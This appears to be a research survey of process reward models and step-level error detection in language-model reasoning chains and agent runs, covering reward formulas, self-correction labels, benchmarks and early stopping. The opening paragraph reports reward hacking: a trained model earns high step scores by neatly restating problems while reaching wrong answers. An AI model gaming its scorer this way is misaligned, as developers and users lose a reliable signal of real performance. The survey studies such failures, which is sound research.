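A model trained with the product of step scores as its reward can learn to exploit the scorer. On a set of hard problems, the process reward model gave this model's solutions an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.20 for VeriGate's. A different process reward model gave the same solutions only 0.03, compared with 0.14 for VeriGate's. Both trained models got less than 2% of the answers right. One solution earned a high score by carefully restating the problem in numbered steps, but then reached a wrong answer.

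VeriGate's formula has a weakness too, because it can favor early steps over equally good later ones. If all four steps in a chain score 0.9, they receive sums of 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9. In a group of such chains, training would encourage the first two steps and discourage the last two. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum does not change the advantages. But if the scorer rates every step 0.1 higher, the first sum rises by 0.4 and the last by only 0.1, so the proof does not cover that case. Cheng and colleagues blamed this kind of summing when training collapsed in their experiments, which is another reason to use such rewards sparingly.

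### Checking the reasoning without locating the error

A reward can also depend on the reasoning without scoring separate steps. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, rewarded a solution only if its final answer was right and a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the derivation as sound. This reward applies to the whole chain, so it doesn't identify which step failed. The lucky variant of the pen chain, which reaches 108 through two mistakes, would get no reward.

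Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The largest gains were on competition mathematics, such as AIME 2024, where the smaller model improved from 21.0% to 29.6%. But the larger model fell from 41.3% to 31.6% on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions.

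The judge correctly classified only 45.9% of a separate set of difficult solutions that had right answers but flawed derivations. Wang and colleagues also trained models with several weaker judges, and those better at assessing whole derivations generally produced better models. They did not test whether telling the model where a derivation failed would improve the results further.

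## Long self-correcting chains and tool-using agents

Most of the chains in the comparisons so far were short solutions by small open models, but reasoning models write much longer ones. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) collected 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, on AIME competition problems. The traces averaged about 9,000 words, and the median trace had 330 lines on the 2024 problems and 405 on the 2025 ones. With one step per line, even a checker with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would flag 28% of sound 330-line chains, if the false alarms were independent.

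These models also try approaches, drop them and correct themselves, so a chain that reaches the right answer often contains wrong steps. Rules designed for direct solutions can fail on such chains. For instance, Cochran's test requires uncertainty to fall at every step, and almost no chains from a DeepSeek reasoning model passed it.

### Labels that allow for recovery

In the recovered variant of the pen chain, a perfect step scorer flags the 34-dollar discount. A system that judges the chain by its lowest step score then rejects a correct answer. The table shows how three labelling rules treat this chain.

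| Step | Label up to the first error | Once wrong, always wrong | Propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (48 pens) | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 (144 dollars) | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 (discount of 34) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 ("Wait", 36) | None | Wrong | Right |
| 5 (108 dollars) | None | Wrong | Right |

The last column uses the rules from *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025). As in *AudioProcessBench*, a later step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake (error propagation) and right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach (error cessation). The label of the last step indicates whether the answer still rests on an uncorrected error. It is "right" for the recovered chain and "wrong" for the original chain and the lucky one. A system that uses these labels should therefore judge a chain by the score of its last step instead of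 its lowest step score.

Yang and colleagues tested three existing PRMs on solutions that all reached the right answer. Some solutions had no errors, and others contained errors that the model later corrected. The table shows how often each PRM accepted these solutions.

| Process reward model | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
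| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

They then had a reasoning model label long chains under the two new rules and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million samples. When the PRM chose among 64 solutions per problem, it got 81.6% right on MATH-500, compared with 77.8% for the best rival. On AIME 2024, it tied with the best rival at 26.7%. Its F1 score for classifying single steps was the highest, at 0.83 against 0.77. The F1 comparison probably favours the new PRM, because its rivals were trained on labels that treat the steps after an error differently.

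Rollout labels become less reliable when models often correct themselves. When Yang and colleagues labelled the same solutions with rollouts from two different models, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as the number of steps grew. To address this, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* has a language model read the continuation and counts a step as wrong if the continuation had to fix a flaw in it, even if the answer is right.

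When a model applies error propagation, one false alarm can spread to later steps. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), 44.48% of the false alarms were steps that the detector marked as inheriting an earlier error. In the worst chains, the detector wrongly flagged one early statement and then a long run of later steps.

### Finding errors in long chains

DeltaBench (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*) tests whether models can find the errors in long chains. It contains 1,236 chains by three reasoning models. The chains average 4,418 tokens and cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 grouped their paragraphs into sections that each handle one subtask, about 16 per chain, and human annotators marked the sections that contained errors. He, Li and colleagues chose chains that were likely to contain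 errors, so the benchmark doesn't show how common errors are.

A model has to identify every faulty section, including those after the first error. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections in an average chain, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score was 40.8%, compared with 29.2% for the best PRM. The section that PRM rated lowest was faulty in 49% of chains. The prompted models got worse as chains grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. The PRMs were steadier but scored lower overall.

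Those results date from early 2025, and newer models are much better at locating errors, at least in short chains. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested newer models on the five tasks that Tyen and colleagues used in 2023. Averaged over the tasks, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 located 83.7% of the errors and GPT-OSS-120B located 77.0%, compared with 39.8% for GPT-4. Current models would probably do far better on DeltaBench than GPT-4-turbo did, but we can't estimate by how much from these short chains.

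### Useful and harmful backtracking

Whether an error matters depends on what the model does next. Von Recum and colleagues took correct chains from nine open reasoning models, altered one step, and let each model continue eight times. In the version where they added a wrong reasoning step, most models still reached the right answer in most continuations on nearly every problem. For eight of the nine models, the wrong step made the chain only 9% to 32% longer on average.

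A flag on a wrong step is therefore weak evidence that the answer will be wrong, at least on problems the model can solve. The study used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so recovery is probably less common on harder ones. The errors were also planted, which may have made them easier to notice.

Recovery from an error often begins with an expression of doubt such as "Wait". When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the chain so far, the paraphrase was more assertive. The original model then continued in that style, expressing doubt about half as often as usual, and its accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. A scorer that treats every hesitation as a bad sign would penalise the behaviour that repairs errors.

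The timing of the doubt is more informative. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had Qwen3-8B rate how strongly each line of its traces retracted or redid earlier work. On the 2024 problems, nearly 80% of correct traces and 98% of wrong ones had at least one strong backtrack. The first one typically came after about 2,500 words in correct traces and 3,500 in wrong ones. In the last 5% of a trace, strong backtracks made up less than 2% of lines in correct traces and almost 10% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also had more than three times as many clusters of backtracks.

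These averages pool easy and hard problems, so some of the difference may reflect problem difficulty. Length alone is also a strong signal. Discarding traces over 12,000 words raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 73.2% to 80.6%, but removed 30% of the traces.

### Pooling answers from one chain

A long chain has many points from which the model could have finished differently. Hammoud and colleagues split chains at words such as "Wait", have the model finish from each cut, and return the most common of the resulting answers instead of the one at the end of the original chain.

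The paper tested seven open models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each. The largest gains in accuracy were four problems (13.3 percentage points) on AIME 2024 and three problems (10 points) on AIME 2025. Accuracy fell in two of the comparisons, by two problems in one and one problem in the other. The paper reports no case in which the original answer was right and the pooled answer wrong, but there must have been some for accuracy to fall.

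The method saves no tokens, since it needs an extra completion for every unit. Hammoud and colleagues did not compare it with majority voting over independent chains using the same number of tokens. They also capped each model call at 8,192 new tokens. In a test by Belkhiter and colleagues, a DeepSeek model that both studies used averaged 13,096 tokens on AIME problems. The cap therefore probably cut off many original chains, while each completion from a later point got another 8,192 tokens. Some of the gain may come from the extra tokens.

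Pooling also gives early answers the same weight as late ones, which can undo a correction. The recovered pen chain has two units, one before "Wait" and one after. If the first completion keeps the wrong discount and gives 110, it ties with the second's 108. The method breaks ties in favour of the earlier answer, so it returns 110. Long traces have more units, but a correction near the end can still be outvoted.

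### Stopping when the model starts checking

Belkhiter and colleagues designed TRACES, which uses step labels to stop reasoning early and save tokens. They found that, on training problems the models solved, the right answer first became available after about a third of the steps on average. After that point, the models wrote fewer steps that restated the problem or recalled definitions, and more that verified the answer or drew a conclusion.

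A small classifier tags each paragraph as the model writes it. If $c_i$ is the number of restating or recalling steps so far and $e_i$ the number of verifying or concluding steps, TRACES computes

$$R_i=\frac{c_i}{c_i+e_i}$$

The program stops the chain when $R_i$ has been at or below a threshold for five steps in a row, then prompts the model for an answer. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, a chain with six constructive steps and three checks is still above the threshold ($R=0.67$), but a fourth check lowers the ratio to 0.6 and starts the five-step count. TRACES thus stops chains that look finished, unlike DeepConf, which stops chains that look weak.

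The table shows accuracy for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with the share of tokens saved in brackets. The last column shows results when the model is told to be brief, with no monitoring.

| Test | Full chain | TRACES, threshold 0.4 | TRACES, threshold 0.6 | Instruction to be brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.0% | 90.9% (10%) | 90.6% (14%) | 87.3% (29%) |
| MATH-500 | 92.3% | 89.2% (15%) | 81.1% (36%) | 88.6% (31%) |
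| AIME 2023–24 | 48.3% | 41.7% (20%) | 30.0% (39%) | 50.0% (15%) |
| GPQA science questions | 60.3% | 58.9% (19%) | 60.3% (35%) | 57.1% (32%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.2% | 66.9% (23%) | 66.5% (29%) | 67.5% (8%) |

The TRACES abstract reports savings of 20% to 50% at comparable accuracy. The results support this on the science and general questions but not on competition mathematics, where TRACES lost many right answers. On MATH-500 and AIME, instructing the model to be brief gave a better trade-off than TRACES. A model solving a hard problem may check its work because it has found an error, and a rule that counts types of step can't distinguish this from needless checking.

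Much of the checking after an answer seems needless. Chen and colleagues, who sorted steps into 17 mental processes, looked at what happened when two reasoning models checked answers they had already given. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all of them formatting errors. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Better instructions can make these checks more useful. In 62 cases where a check had failed to correct a wrong answer, Chen and colleagues cut the chain after that answer and prompted the model to find the cause of the failure and change its strategy. This corrected 43 of them. The test included only wrong answers, so it could not measure how often the prompt would make right answers wrong. They also did not report how many a plain retry would have fixed.

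### When steps are actions

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web, editing files or sending messages. Its mistakes can have effects that later reasoning cannot undo. Suppose an agent handles the pen order, makes the same error in the discount, charges the customer 110 dollars and emails the invoice. If it then writes "Wait, a quarter of 144 is 36", it has corrected the calculation, but the customer has still paid 2 dollars too much.

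An early flag can therefore be more useful than a more accurate verdict at the end. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 orders, 50 have a wrong charge that costs 40 dollars to put right. A step scorer checks each charge before it goes through and flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. A person reviews each flagged charge for 1 dollar. The reviews cost 125 dollars in total and prevent 30 wrong charges, which saves 1,200 dollars. A perfect verdict at the end would identify all 50 wrong charges but prevent none of them. The system only needs to pause before actions that are hard to undo, so false alarms on harmless steps don't interrupt the work.

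*AgentProcessBench* measures how well models judge agents' steps. It has 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, including web research, tool use and customer service. Two experts independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps, agreed on 89.1%, and settled the rest through discussion. The label is +1 for a correct step that makes progress, 0 for reasonable exploration with little effect, and −1 for an error or harmful action. Steps that depend on an error also get −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated subtask.

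The best of the 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking enabled, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly. By the paper's statistics, about 63% of the steps are +1, so a judge that labelled every step +1 would score about 63%. Several small open models scored lower than that. In 65.8% of runs, the best judge correctly identified the first error or recognised that there was none. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and judges often mistook them for useful ones.

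These figures don't show how well a judge would prevent bad actions. In the benchmark, the judge reads the complete run, including the results of the action. A live monitor has to decide before the action, with less evidence.

In the web-research tasks, 12.4% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, so rejecting every run with a flagged step would discard some successful runs. The share of correct steps is also a poor predictor of success. The smallest agent had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up on hard tasks before making more mistakes.

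Step verdicts can still help choose among finished runs. With eight runs per web-research task, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode chose a successful run for 56.6% of tasks when it judged only the outcome. Its success rate rose to 64.2% when it also used its step verdicts to choose among the runs it had judged successful. These percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, which would make the gain about four tasks. When it judged each step without passing errors on to later steps, its success rate fell to 50.9%. The same change hurt Gemini but helped DeepSeek without thinking, which suggests that only a strong judge benefits from tracking how errors spread.

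### Hidden chains

Step-level flags require access to the steps, and many providers don't show them in full. Belkhiter and colleagues limited their study to open models because closed ones such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 gave only summaries of their reasoning. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), a study of how models follow paths in images, counted self-corrections in full traces where it could, but still had to use summaries for three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

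A summary can leave out an error, its correction or both. For the recovered pen chain, it might include only that the model applied the discount and got 108. If it included the 34-dollar discount but not the correction, a scorer would flag an error that no longer affects the answer. With only a summary, the user also can't cut the chain at the incorrect step and have the model continue from there.

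The provider can still score the full chain and pass on the flags. Users can also check an agent's actions, because the tool calls have to reach their systems even if the reasoning stays hidden. For example, a wrong charge of 110 dollars is visible in the payment request.

### When the text is not the computation

Even a complete chain may not describe the computation that produced the answer, because a language model computes with internal vectors and some of that work may never appear in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests for "hidden self-correction" by planting an arithmetic error in a chain and checking the rest of the reasoning and the final answer separately. If the written reasoning keeps the error but the answer is right, the model must have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

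Models that reason in internal vectors instead of text can correct themselves without visible steps. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked the answer that such a model favoured at each internal step on multiple-choice questions. One version of the model settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases, and 52% of those switches led to the right answer. A scorer that reads text would have no steps to flag, but one that reads internal states could follow the changes.

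Written steps can also have little influence on the answer. Chen and colleagues replaced individual steps with incompatible alternatives, let the model continue, and checked whether it still reached the right answer. On a scale where 1 means the original step was needed, the average score over ten problems was only 0.41. The test was small, and a model may recover from a changed step even if it had used the original one. Still, a flag on a dispensable step is weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

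The text of a chain can affect the answer, however. When von Recum and colleagues rewrote a chain in a more assertive style, both the model's continuation and its accuracy changed. Editing a chain can also test whether a flagged step matters. If the model keeps giving the same answer after the program corrects the step, the error probably didn't determine the answer. The flag may still be useful to a reader who needs a sound written argument, but it is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong.
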